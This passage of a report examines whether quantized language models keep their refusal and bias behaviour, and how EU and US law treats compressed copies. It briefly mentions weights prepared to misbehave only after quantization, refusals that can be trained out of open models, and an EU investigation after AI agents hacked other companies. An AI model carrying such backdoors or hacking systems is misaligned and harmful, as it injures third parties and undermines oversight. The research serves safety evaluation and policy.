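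Ferrara did not run this open-ended test on the 16-bit original, which is a bigger problem than the disagreement between judges. Without that comparison, the results can't support the paper's statement that the quantized model reaches users "measurably more biased". The original may produce stereotypes unprompted just as often. If so, the developer's mistake would be leaving open-ended questions out of its tests, and repeating the same short tests on the 4-bit file would not fix it.

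In a further experiment on five other model families, Ferrara compared 8-bit copies, which should be close to the originals, with 2-bit ones. Every change was small enough to be noise, but the samples were also small. On a second open-ended benchmark, the share of Qwen3.6-27B's answers that Claude judged to contain biased continuations rose from 13.5% at 5.2 bits to 23.0% at 2.8 bits, and the other judge also recorded a rise. Heavy compression may therefore increase this kind of bias, but there is little evidence here that ordinary 4-bit compression does.

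The original model's safety results also may not carry over equally across languages. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto tested safety in English, Korean and Arabic and found that quantization consistently degraded it. Ferrara cites their work as finding the worst damage outside English. Google's safety prompts for Gemma 3 were only in English, so they could not reveal losses in other languages.

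### Researchers' copies and official files

Nobody appears to have published an independent safety test of Google's Gemma QAT files or Meta's SpinQuant and QLoRA versions of Llama 3.2. Nearly all the evidence concerns copies that researchers or other third parties made with general-purpose tools. The 4-bit and 2-bit versions of Gemma 4 31B in Ferrara's study, for example, were not Google's QAT files. Kaya says the matched-error experiments do not cover developers' QAT pipelines.

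The official files could well be safer than these copies. Google trained the Gemma 3 QAT files to match the original's output probabilities, which should preserve refusals if the training text included harmful requests. Meta's QLoRA shares its name with the worst method in Chen and colleagues' table, but Meta's training data included safety prompts. That method's figure of 42.3% after training on ten harmless conversations is therefore very weak evidence about Meta's model.

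Caution is also warranted because Google doesn't say which prompts it used for the extra training, and Meta's SpinQuant files are closer to the PTQ copies that researchers have studied. Kaya's results for AWQ and Q4_K_M also make it risky to predict one file's refusals from another's. Kaya notes that someone can deliberately prepare weights that misbehave only once quantized, though the other concerns here don't involve bad intent.

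One developer, Reflection, has published the missing safety comparison for its own files. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers a 501-billion-parameter model that the company offers at 16 bits, at 8 bits and in the 4-bit format NVFP4. The 16-bit version refused harmful requests or steered away from them 88.9% of the time, compared with 89.7% for the 8-bit version and 88.5% for the 4-bit version.

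These figures are consistent with the view that the original model's safety results carry over, and they come from released files, not research copies. However, the developer was testing its own product, and the figures are averages over many kinds of harm, so they could hide changes in opposite directions. They give users of the 4-bit Beam a refusal rate for the file they are running. Outsiders could make the same comparison for Gemma and Llama 3.2, since Google and Meta publish the 16-bit originals alongside the compressed files.

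## Whether retained quality can stand in for a safety test

Reflection reports refusal rates for each version of Beam, but other developers mostly offer evidence of quality, such as Meta's capability scores for its 4-bit Llama files or Google's statement that its QAT models perform almost like the originals. A compressed file that has lost almost nothing on benchmarks may still have become less safe. Some teams assume it hasn't, so they check quality first and cut or postpone the safety tests if the results look good.

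In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Sahil Kadadekar, an independent researcher, tested whether retained quality can stand in for a safety test. The study covers six models from four families, with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Each model has up to eight compressed versions, in llama.cpp formats from 8 bits down to 2 and in AWQ and GPTQ at 4 bits. Including the six baselines, usually at 16 bits, the study has 51 rows of results.

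### Files that kept their quality and lost refusals

Kadadekar measured quality mainly by comparing replies with reference answers, using BERTScore for similarity in meaning and ROUGE-L for shared word sequences. A third score measured coherence. The safety prompts covered harmful requests, jailbreaks, truthfulness and social bias.

A file counted as a "hidden danger" if its quality stayed within 2 points of the baseline, or rose, while its refusal rate fell by at least 10 points. Nine of the 45 compressed files met this rule:

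| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore | Change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |

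All nine files would have passed a check based only on BERTScore. Seven of them are among the study's 11 AWQ and GPTQ files. A quality check would have caught the AWQ and GPTQ versions of Qwen2.5 1.5B, which lost both quality and safety.

The milder llama.cpp formats did much better. At Q5_K_M (roughly 5 bits) and above, no file's refusal rate, as scored by an AI judge, changed by more than 2.7 points. The Q4_K_M files stayed within the same limit, but Kadadekar's full set of checks rejected one of the six.

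Kadadekar also correlated 36 pairs of quality and safety measures within each model. For every pair, higher quality went with better safety in some models and with worse safety in others. Each correlation is based on only a few files, so its sign alone is weak evidence. But mixed signs are what unrelated measures would usually produce, since all six models would show the same sign only about 3% of the time.

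### How much weight the result can bear

The rise of more than 8 points in BERTScore is suspicious because rounding is unlikely to improve a small model that much. The score may instead reflect a change in style or length. Kadadekar also ran multiple-choice knowledge tests on the files but did not use the results in the hidden-danger rule. The study is therefore strong evidence against using text similarity to judge safety, and weaker evidence against using accuracy scores like those Meta publishes.

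The refusal figures also depend on how the replies are labelled. By the AI judge's labels, the largest change among the GPTQ files was 51 points, not 68. No Q3_K_S file changed by more than 8.2 points on those labels, which is too little for the Q3_K_S row to meet the rule. No people labelled replies. A second AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed with the first on 89.9% of 11,470 replies, and Kadadekar reports that its labels did not change the classification of any dangerous row.

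Software differences could also be a cause, because Kadadekar ran the llama.cpp files in one program and the AWQ and GPTQ files in others. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) measured this effect on two models that choose answers from fixed lists. Changing the program at 16 bits altered at most 0.67% of 2,400 answers, while 4-bit quantization altered 3.5% to 5.8%. Ordinary differences in arithmetic are therefore very unlikely to explain a loss of 50 points or more, though a program that formatted the prompts differently could have a larger effect.

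Kaya and Kadadekar got quite different results from the same methods on the same model, Llama 3.2 3B. Kaya's GPTQ copy complied with jailbreak prompts 5.2 percentage points less often than the original, and the AWQ copy showed no significant change. In Kadadekar's study, both methods lowered the refusal rate by more than 20 points. They used different prompts and conversion tools, so we can't tell which difference mattered, but GPTQ clearly doesn't always weaken refusals.

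Kadadekar's Llama files are not Meta's either. Meta also used GPTQ for its SpinQuant files, but rotated the weights first. The large losses in Kadadekar's copies are therefore a good reason to test Meta's files, but we can't reliably predict the result from them. The study also doesn't cover models above 7 billion parameters.

Kaya's experiments support the same conclusion with a different measure of quality. Kaya recorded how well each copy predicted the original model's replies to 200 harmless prompts, which converts into a rise in perplexity. The Llama rows below come from the jailbreak test and the Qwen rows from the forced-opening test:

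| Copy | Rise in perplexity | Change in compliance, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, half the 4-bit rounding error | 0.5% | −5.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 3.9% | −10.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, 4-bit | 15% | +6.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, MXFP4 | 30% | −0.7 |

The copy that lost the most quality showed no significant shift in behaviour, but another copy shifted clearly even though a perplexity check would probably miss its loss of quality. On this evidence, readers can learn very little about refusals from the perplexity figure that Google gives for the Gemma 3 QAT files.

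### A cheap screen for risky files

Kadadekar proposes a screen to decide which compressed files need a full safety test. It looks at how a model words its refusals. Models that refuse reliably tend to reuse a stock opening, and files that lost refusals also tended to lose the stock opening and write longer, more varied refusals. The screen compares four features with the baseline: the share of refusals that use the most common opening, the rate of unique openings, the overall variety of openings, and the average length of a refusal. The score is

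$$\sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i\,\phi_i$$

where $\phi_i$ is the size of the change in feature $i$, scaled from 0 to 1 across the study, and $w_i$ is a weight. Features that tracked the loss of refusals more closely get more weight.

In the GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B, the share of refusals that began with the usual opening fell by 34 points, and the average refusal grew by 68 tokens. The file scored 0.43, above the high-risk threshold of 0.40. Of the 45 compressed files, 23 scored below 0.10, which counts as low risk, and none of those was a hidden danger or the one near miss.

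This result may overstate the screen's accuracy because Kadadekar set the weights and cutoffs on the same 45 files. Recalculating the weights with one file left out at a time gave the same outcome, but the features and cutoffs stayed fixed. Catching ten out of ten is also compatible with a true catch rate as low as 72%. Kadadekar acknowledges these limits and recommends recalibrating the screen for larger models, other judges and other languages. Recalibration requires full safety tests on a fresh set of files, which the screen is meant to avoid.

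A more basic problem is that the screen saves little work. To see how a model words its refusals, a tester has to send harmful prompts to both the original and the copy and collect the replies, and counting the refusals then takes little extra effort. Kadadekar reports that generating the replies took about 35 hours of GPU time for all 51 rows and that the first AI judge took about 15 more. That is roughly one hour per file, and about half of the replies were to general-knowledge questions. The screen also placed all 11 AWQ and GPTQ files outside the low-risk group, so it would have saved no tests where the danger was greatest. It could still be useful as an extra warning sign in a test that the developer runs anyway.

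### What the quality claims rest on

Even if quality scores can't replace a safety test, they should at least show that a compressed model has kept its quality. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) checked the evidence behind 17 published claims that a compressed model is as good, or nearly as good, as its original. The claims came from seven research papers, seven model cards or company blogs, and three pieces of vendor documentation. Singh excluded one because the quoted sentence did not appear in its source, which left 16.

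None of the 16 sources stated in advance how large a difference would still count as equivalent. Ten gave no number with the claim, only words such as "negligible". The other six gave a result measured afterwards, such as a percentage of the original score. None released the answers to individual questions for the tasks the claim covered, although three did so for other tasks.

Meta's announcement of the quantized Llama models is one of the 16. Singh could not assess it because it gives no sample size, baseline score or numerical difference, and its main evidence is a chart. The scores in Meta's model card supply some of the missing information. Singh cites the SpinQuant paper as a good example because it reports the differences in accuracy without calling the models equivalent.

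Singh notes that the audit doesn't show any claim to be false. Eleven sources gave enough detail for a calculation, and ten of them had tested on enough questions to support a claim of equivalence within 2 points. The eleventh, the original GPTQ paper, used 1,838 questions, short of the estimated 2,010 needed, but would have had enough under a slightly different assumption. Still, readers need a stated margin to know what the developer was claiming, and the individual answers to check it.

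Singh's own experiment gives another reason to distrust general claims about a method. Singh made five GPTQ versions of Llama 3.2 3B, changing only which passages from the same text collection were used for calibration. Their MMLU scores differed by up to 6.4 points. A developer who quotes a score from one run and ships a file from another could therefore misstate the shipped model's score by several points.

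### Errors that cancel

Benchmark scores can hide cancelling changes, just as bias scores and refusal rates can. Singh's most striking example is a 4-bit copy of a 7-billion-parameter model, tested on 198 geography questions. The original and the copy each answered 85 correctly, but the copy got 34 questions wrong that the original had got right, and 34 right that the original had got wrong. Answers therefore changed between right and wrong on 68 questions, a churn of 34%.

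This case is extreme, and the test was small. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons from public records, covering models of 1.3 to 405 billion parameters. The median change in score was 2.2 points, and the median churn was 12.0%. The two scores were identical in 145 comparisons, but some answers had changed in 128 of those.

Large tests have the same problem. In Blagojevich and Sunderland's study, a Q4_K_M version of a 27-billion-parameter model answered 31,275 questions and got six fewer right than the original, but 436 answers had changed from right to wrong and 430 from wrong to right.

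The cache experiments by Xu and colleagues include a refusal test with an even smaller net change than Mistral-7B's. With a 4-bit cache, Mixtral-8x7B refused 38.4% of 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, compared with 37.5% before. But it answered 19 requests that it had previously refused and refused 22 that it had previously answered, so its behavior changed on nearly 13% of the requests.

Churn also makes a small difference harder to establish. As more individual outcomes change in both directions, the net result depends more on which prompts happened to be in the test.

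### How many prompts a refusal test needs

Singh gives a formula for the number of questions needed to show that two models are equivalent:

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645 + 0.842)\,\sqrt{d}}{m}\right)^2$$

Here $d$ is the churn and $m$ is the equivalence margin, both as fractions. Each question scores −1, 0 or +1 depending on whether the copy does worse than the original, the same or better. If gains and losses balance, the variance of this score is $d$, so the standard error of the average over $n$ questions is $\sqrt{d/n}$. The 1.645 comes from requiring the 90% confidence interval to stay inside the margin, and the 0.842 is meant to give an 80% chance of passing.

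Singh derived this for accuracy and does not apply it to refusals. The arithmetic should carry over, since a reply to a harmful request can also be scored as one of two outcomes, refused or answered. With a churn of 10%, a refusal test would need about 1,546 prompts for a margin of 2 points and about 248 for a margin of 5 points.

The right figure for churn depends on the prompts. In Kaya's tests of 4-bit copies, at most 3.4% of outcomes changed on plain harmful requests, compared with about 17% for Llama 3.2 3B on jailbreak prompts:

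| Churn | Prompts for a 5-point margin | Prompts for a 2-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4% (plain requests) | 84 | 523 |
| 10% | 248 | 1,546 |
| 17% (jailbreak prompts) | 415 | 2,589 |

These are minimum figures, because the formula assumes that the two models have the same true refusal rate. If the copy's true refusal rate is one point lower, only one point of a 2-point margin is left, and at 10% churn the test needs about 6,180 prompts. A copy whose true refusal rate is 2 points lower can't pass at any sample size.

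The 80% chance of passing applies if the tester only wants to rule out a drop in refusals, which is usually the concern with harmful prompts. If the tester also wants to rule out an increase, the chance falls to about 60%, and raising it back to 80% takes about 2,142 prompts for the 2-point margin or 343 for the 5-point margin.

Existing test sets are mostly big enough for the wider margin but not the narrower one. The next table includes *BioTIER* (2026), a set of prompts for testing refusals in biology, and XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that some models wrongly refuse. Kadadekar's refusal losses are all multiples of 1/220, so those rates seem to rest on 220 prompts. The last column gives the smallest margin that each set could support at 10% churn:

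| Test set | Prompts | Smallest margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Kaya, plain harmful requests | 562 | 3.3 |
| *BioTIER* | 542 | 3.4 |
| Xu and colleagues, harmful requests | 520 | 3.4 |
| Kaya, jailbreak prompts | 400 | 3.9 |
| Xu and colleagues, HarmBench | 320 | 4.4 |
| XSTest, harmless prompts | 250 | 5.0 |
| *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, refusals | about 220 | 5.3 |

A 5-point margin is generous for safety. If the original model answers 10% of harmful requests, a copy that answers nearly 15% could still count as equivalent, despite giving almost 50% more harmful replies. A 2-point margin is easier to defend. For plain requests, where churn is low, a set the size of Kaya's 562 prompts would be enough to test equivalence within that margin. Jailbreak tests would need several times as many prompts as the sets listed here contain.

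Testers can combine question sets to reach these numbers, but rewording the same questions adds less information than writing new ones. SORRY-Bench includes rewritten versions of its questions, so Kaya grouped the results by the 120 underlying questions.

Automated scoring can also overstate churn. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) examines how grouping requests affects a model's replies. A human reviewer checked 63 apparent changes in behaviour and found only 17 genuine ones. Many of the rest were refusals in different words. Reviewing the changed replies by hand would therefore make a test more accurate, and at 10% churn a test with 1,546 prompts would produce only about 155 pairs to read.

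Testing a small model takes a modest amount of computing time. At the speeds in Kadadekar's quantization study, generating and judging 1,546 replies from both the original and the copy would take four to five hours of GPU time. A 27-billion-parameter model would take longer, but the number of prompts needed depends on the churn and the margin, not on model size.

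## How EU law treats a compressed version of a model

Testing whether a small compressed model still refuses harmful requests takes a few hours of GPU time, so a legal requirement to do so would add little work for developers. The European Union's AI Act already requires safety evaluations for some models. It applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, including by uploading weights for download, wherever the company is based. Its requirements for a 4-bit copy depend mainly on how advanced the original model is and who made the copy.

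### Who owes what

The Act places most duties on the provider, the company that develops a model and puts it on the market under its own name. Its rules for general-purpose models cover models that can competently do a wide range of tasks. Under the rough test in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a language model is general-purpose if its training used more than $10^{23}$ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic). Developers typically use about that much to train a model with one billion weights on a large amount of data.

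Above $10^{25}$ FLOP, the Act presumes that a model has capabilities matching the most advanced ones and therefore poses "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm to things like public health or security. The Commission can also designate a model below that line. The duties grow with the category:

| Kind of model | What its provider must do |
|---|---|
| General-purpose, free and open-source licence | Adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data |
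| General-purpose, any other licence | The same, plus keep technical documentation for the authorities and inform companies that build on the model |
| Systemic risk, any licence | All of the above, plus evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft |

Only the last row includes a duty to run safety tests. The technical documentation must contain the results of the model's evaluation, but this only requires the provider to record tests. The provider of a small open model can therefore comply without producing a safety result for any version of it. The licence must be genuinely open, though. For example, the Commission would not accept one that requires separate permission above a certain number of monthly users.

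Users might at least learn from the documentation which file a provider tested. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists what companies that build on a model should receive, including the model's architecture, its intended tasks and the tools needed to run it. The list doesn't include numerical precision, but it is only a summary, so the omission is weak evidence that the full requirement leaves precision out too.

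These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

### When the provider compresses its own model

In its guidelines, the European Commission notes that techniques such as distillation, quantization and merging weights make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. It therefore takes a broad view of a model's lifecycle, which starts with the large pre-training run. Any later development by the provider or on its behalf, even after release, belongs to the same model.

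A provider's own 4-bit version is therefore not a new model, and the duties that apply to the original continue to apply. If the original poses systemic risk, the provider must still keep its documentation up to date and assess systemic risks continuously, with more thorough assessments at regular intervals and "before key decisions in the lifecycle of the model".

The same rule also helps a provider that doesn't want to repeat its tests. Placing a model on the market for the first time requires a new assessment, but publishing the 4-bit version probably doesn't count as that, because it is the same model. The provider could argue that its existing assessment is enough. The Commission doesn't say whether releasing a compressed version is a key decision, but it would be reasonable to treat a first release for phones as one, since it changes who can run the model.

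The rule also affects deadlines. The extension to August 2027 covers older models throughout their lifecycle, so it seems to include a 4-bit version that the provider adds in 2026.

Distilled models are harder to classify. Google DeepMind distilled the Gemma 3 models during pre-training, so each seems to have had its own large pre-training run and would probably count as a separate model. But the Commission cites both distillation and quantization as reasons for its broad view, and it gives no worked example of either.

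The way providers count compute can also reduce a student's duties. They need not include the compute that went into training the teacher. If they train the student on text that the teacher wrote and that isn't publicly accessible, they should include the cost of generating it when checking the systemic-risk threshold. For ordinary training, the Commission offers the approximation

$$C \approx 6PD$$

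where $P$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. A student with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens uses about $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. That is a fourteenth of the systemic-risk threshold, however large the teacher was.

All the duties that apply to a systemic-risk model also apply to its 4-bit copy, but a student model distilled from the original may not require safety tests unless the Commission designates it. This is odd because the original's refusal rate predicts the student's much less reliably than the copy's.

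### When someone else compresses it

The Commission calls an outsider who alters a model, for example by quantizing it, a downstream modifier. It treats such a person or company as the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test for this is

$$C_{\text{modification}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\, C_{\text{original}}$$

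where both sides are training compute. The test doesn't apply to the original provider.

Llama 3.2 1B shows how far quantization falls below this line. Meta reports the GPU hours for training the original and for making each 4-bit version:

| Work | GPU hours | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Training the original | 370,000 | 100% |
| One-third threshold | 123,333 | 33.3% |
| QLoRA version | 1,300 | 0.35% |
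| SpinQuant version | 1.7 | 0.0005% |

Meta made the QLoRA and SpinQuant versions itself, so they belong to the lifecycle of the original model. An outside developer would have needed about 95 times as many GPU hours as QLoRA took, or more than 70,000 times as many as SpinQuant took, to become a provider.

GPU hours only approximate compute, because chips differ in speed and rarely run at full capacity, but the imprecision is too small to change the conclusion here. Even if the chips had worked twice as efficiently during QLoRA as during the original training, QLoRA's share would still be only 0.7%. Using low precision does not reduce the compute total either, because the Commission counts every operation equally.

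An outsider who can't find out or estimate the original model's compute uses a fixed threshold instead, which is a third of $10^{25}$ FLOP for a systemic-risk model and a third of $10^{23}$ FLOP for any other. By the Commission's conversion method, QLoRA's 1,300 hours come to about $2.3 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, roughly 7% of the lower threshold.

The Commission's annex includes an unnamed language model, "Model H", that is very probably Llama 3.2 1B. It has one billion weights and the same 370,000 hours of training. The Commission estimates its compute at $6.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, which is above the threshold for general-purpose models and about a fifteenth of the threshold for systemic risk. Exceeding the lower threshold doesn't settle whether the Act's general-purpose rules cover Llama 3.2 1B, because that threshold is only indicative and the Commission decides case by case.

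DeepSeek's distilled models, which it built from other companies' models, would probably also fall below a third. If its 800,000 or so training samples averaged 10,000 tokens each, one pass through them would be 8 billion tokens. The token counts that the Commission's annex gives for language models range from 3.3 to 36 trillion, so one pass would be about 0.25% of the smallest of these. DeepSeek would then not be the provider of its distilled 70B model under this test, even though Zhou and colleagues found it less safe than the Llama model it came from.

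The original provider may be responsible for a file that a volunteer has quantized. The Commission justifies the threshold by reasoning that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how larger modifications will change the systemic risk. This implies that the provider should take smaller ones into account, including ordinary 4-bit conversions. The Commission doesn't say so explicitly, and it would matter only for systemic-risk models.

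The Commission accepts that few modifications may currently meet the one-third test and describes the test as mainly forward-looking. A volunteer can apply it without testing anything, but it is a poor guide to whether a file needs testing, because quantization can change a model's refusals using almost no compute.

### What the Code of Practice would require

Providers of systemic-risk models can show that they comply with the Act by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary code drafted by groups of experts whose chairs included Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake. Companies that don't sign have to show compliance in some other way. The Safety and Security chapter doesn't mention quantization, so applying it to a 4-bit copy takes some inference:

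| Provision | What signatories agree to do | Likely meaning for a 4-bit copy |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 1.2 | Run lighter-touch evaluations at trigger points | A quick test, if the company makes compression a trigger point |
| Measure 7.1 | Describe the versions on the market and how their risks differ | An entry in the report, but not necessarily a new test |
| Measure 7.6 | Update the report if something materially undermines the case that risks are acceptable | An update if the copy's capabilities or behaviour changed materially |
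| Appendix 2.2 | Compare benchmark scores before treating a model as "similarly safe or safer" | New capability scores, but probably no new refusal rate |

The glossary's description of a "model" seems to cover a popular 4-bit copy. A model can have many versions, such as ones fine-tuned for different purposes or with different safeguards. In risk assessment, the word generally means all the versions that together create the systemic risk, including those that are "used widely".

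Signatories must fully assess a model before placing it on the market. Afterwards they run lighter tests, which can be automated, at trigger points they define and justify in their own safety framework. The suggested criteria for these points include development stages and user access. Compression could count as a development stage, and a phone release would widen access. But a company could define its trigger points only by training compute, and a 1.7-hour conversion would then never trigger a test. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules, could then object that the trigger points were inappropriate.

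Each signatory sends the AI Office a report explaining why the risks of its model are acceptable. The signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this explanation no longer holds, for instance because the model's capabilities or propensities have changed materially. The examples include further post-training, which fits quantization-aware training (QAT) well. They don't mention plain rounding, but they are not exhaustive.

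This provision could be demanding, because if a deliberate change requires an update, the signatory has to finish both the update and a full risk assessment before releasing the changed model. For example, a company that finds its 4-bit version helps with hacking requests far more often than the original would have to reassess the model before releasing that version. But a company that never tests the 4-bit version may not have reasonable grounds to suspect a problem. Published research could provide those grounds, though most of the large losses it reports are in models with 8 billion weights or fewer, which are far smaller than a typical systemic-risk model.

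**Similarly safe or safer models.** A signatory can skip some work if a model is at least as safe as a reference model that it has already assessed. For this comparison, "model" means a single version, so the 16-bit original could serve as the reference for its 4-bit copy. The copy has to meet three conditions for the risk in question:

1. The signatory foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about.
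2. The copy scores no higher than the original on relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error.
3. The signatory knows of no difference, including in safeguards, that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk.

A 16-bit model might solve 40% of a set of hacking tasks and refuse 95% of harmful hacking requests, while its 4-bit copy solves 38% and refuses 80%. The copy easily meets the benchmark condition because it is slightly less capable. A company that has measured refusals knows that the safeguards differ and probably can't use the exemption, but a company that hasn't measured them may not know of any difference.

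Signatories must allow a safety margin for missing information, but the only new test they clearly have to run is a capability test, and capability results carry over best from the original model. Some compressed copies will score slightly higher than the original by chance, and the Code lets signatories disregard minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.

A signatory that meets the conditions needn't bring in independent evaluators for that risk or give outside researchers free access to the model. When outsiders get access, the Code entitles them only to the most capable version on the market and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. The most capable version will usually be the 16-bit original, so they may never receive the 4-bit copy that many people use.

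The Code also covers a narrower range of harms than an ordinary safeguard test. It names four systemic risks that every signatory has to consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and mass manipulation. Signatories also have to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. But a 4-bit model that gives self-harm instructions to a few more users than the original does might not pose a systemic risk, even though a refusal test would detect the change.

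The weak treatment of refusals matters less for models with downloadable weights, because attackers can train refusals away and the Code requires safeguards to withstand such attacks. A provider would therefore struggle to justify releasing such a model by its refusal rate and would have to rely mostly on what the model can't do. Refusals are a more important safeguard for a model behind a service, and outsiders often can't tell which version of it they are using. Signatories must describe the versions in use in their report to the AI Office, but they have to publish a summary of that report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

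### Measuring behaviour instead of compute

*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) proposes judging whether a modified model is new by how differently it behaves, rather than by counting compute. The study was written for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, but doesn't represent the Commission's position. Its method could apply to a provider's own modified versions as well as to an outsider's.

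They list quantization among the changes that affect a model's behaviour. In a table of possible shortcuts for predicting the size of such an effect, they mark cost, compute and data as not applicable to quantization, although some methods, such as GPTQ, do use data. The only shortcut they consider applicable is the strength of the quantization, such as the number of bits. This is a serious objection to using the one-third test on quantized files, because the test relies on compute.

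Their preferred method estimates a model's level in each of four broad cognitive domains and adds up the differences:

$$d = \sum_{i=1}^{4} |C_{o,i} - C_{a,i}|$$

Here $C_{o,i}$ is the original model's level in domain $i$ and $C_{a,i}$ is the altered model's level. Suppose the original's levels are 3.2, 2.8, 3.5 and 2.1, and the 4-bit copy's are 3.1, 2.8, 3.3 and 2.0. The distance between them is 0.4. If that is below a chosen threshold, the copy isn't a new model by this measure.

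A second method compares answers to individual questions. A simple version is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if two equally accurate models answered independently. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. In Singh's geography example, both models answered 85 of 198 questions correctly but differed on 68. That gives $c_{\text{obs}} = 0.657$, $c_{\text{exp}} = 0.510$ and $\kappa = 0.30$. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend a more refined measure that also uses the models' probabilities and distinguishes between different wrong answers.

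Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the capability method because general-purpose models are defined by their breadth of capabilities. That makes sense for deciding whether something is a new model, but the method would not detect a loss of refusals. In the example above, the distance would still be 0.4 if the 4-bit copy refused half as many harmful requests. Comparing individual replies to harmful prompts would reveal the change, though $\kappa$ alone wouldn't show whether the copy had become more or less safe. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that a model's propensities, and so its risk, can change while its capabilities stay the same, but they leave measuring this to future work.

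They also outline an experiment for quantization. Researchers would round the weights of several models to 8, 6 and 4 bits, measure the change in capability each time, and check whether the number of bits and the rounding scheme predict that change. If they do, a regulator could set a threshold without testing every file. This might work for capability but looks less promising for refusals, because Kadadekar found that different 4-bit versions of the same model could refuse at very different rates.

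The study sets no threshold, treating that as a policy decision. A behavioural test would also be more work for volunteers, who would have to test both the original model and their own version to learn whether they had become providers. The Commission's compute test is easier to use for deciding who must do the paperwork, but a behavioural measure that included refusals would be better for deciding which model files need closer examination.

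### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties to evaluate models and reduce risks. In October, Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) cited a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other companies. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such hacking. The case concerns what the agents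 did, so it is unlikely to clarify the status of compressed versions.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the EU AI Act and became applicable on 27 July 2026, postpones the rules for high-risk systems and bans apps that create sexual images of people without their consent. The law firm Mayer Brown's summary in *EU AI Act News* (2026) mentions no change to the duties of general-purpose model providers.

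The AI Office could use its new powers to test a 4-bit version itself, and if the file is downloadable, it could start without the developer's help. Companies that build on general-purpose models can also complain to the Office if they believe a provider has broken the rules, and Mätzler notes that the Office has opened a reporting channel for them. A phone developer who found that a 4-bit model refused far less often than its documentation implied could report it there.

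## What US law and government evaluators do about compressed models

The closest US counterparts to the EU's rules on systemic risk are state laws. California enacted the first in September 2025, and New York and Illinois have since adopted texts that copy much of its wording. All three require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report on new models, but let the developers choose the tests.

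Government evaluators work separately from these laws. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) test open-weight models themselves, but they rarely say which of a model's files they ran.

### California's threshold

*California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The count includes the original training and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer makes later. A developer's own 4-bit copy of a frontier model seems to be a frontier model too, because the original training counts towards its total. A volunteer who makes such a copy has no duties under the law, which applies only to developers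 who used that much computing power themselves.

Most of the models with official 4-bit files are far below this threshold. By the approximation $C \approx 6PD$, Google would have needed about 540 trillion training tokens for Gemma 4 31B to reach it, 15 times the largest count in the European Commission's annex. The Llama 3.2 models are much smaller. SB 53 matters mainly for the strongest models, which companies mostly offer as services.

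Distilled models are even less likely to qualify. The law doesn't mention the teacher's training, so a student with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens would reach less than 1% of the threshold, even if its teacher was a frontier model. A student trained on that many tokens would need about 1.1 trillion weights to qualify. The original training might count if a developer made the student by cutting down the frontier model itself and training what was left, because the developer would then be modifying an existing model.

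### When a model is "substantially modified"

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report covers basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, the results of those assessments and the role of outside evaluators. An ordinary system card can serve as the report.

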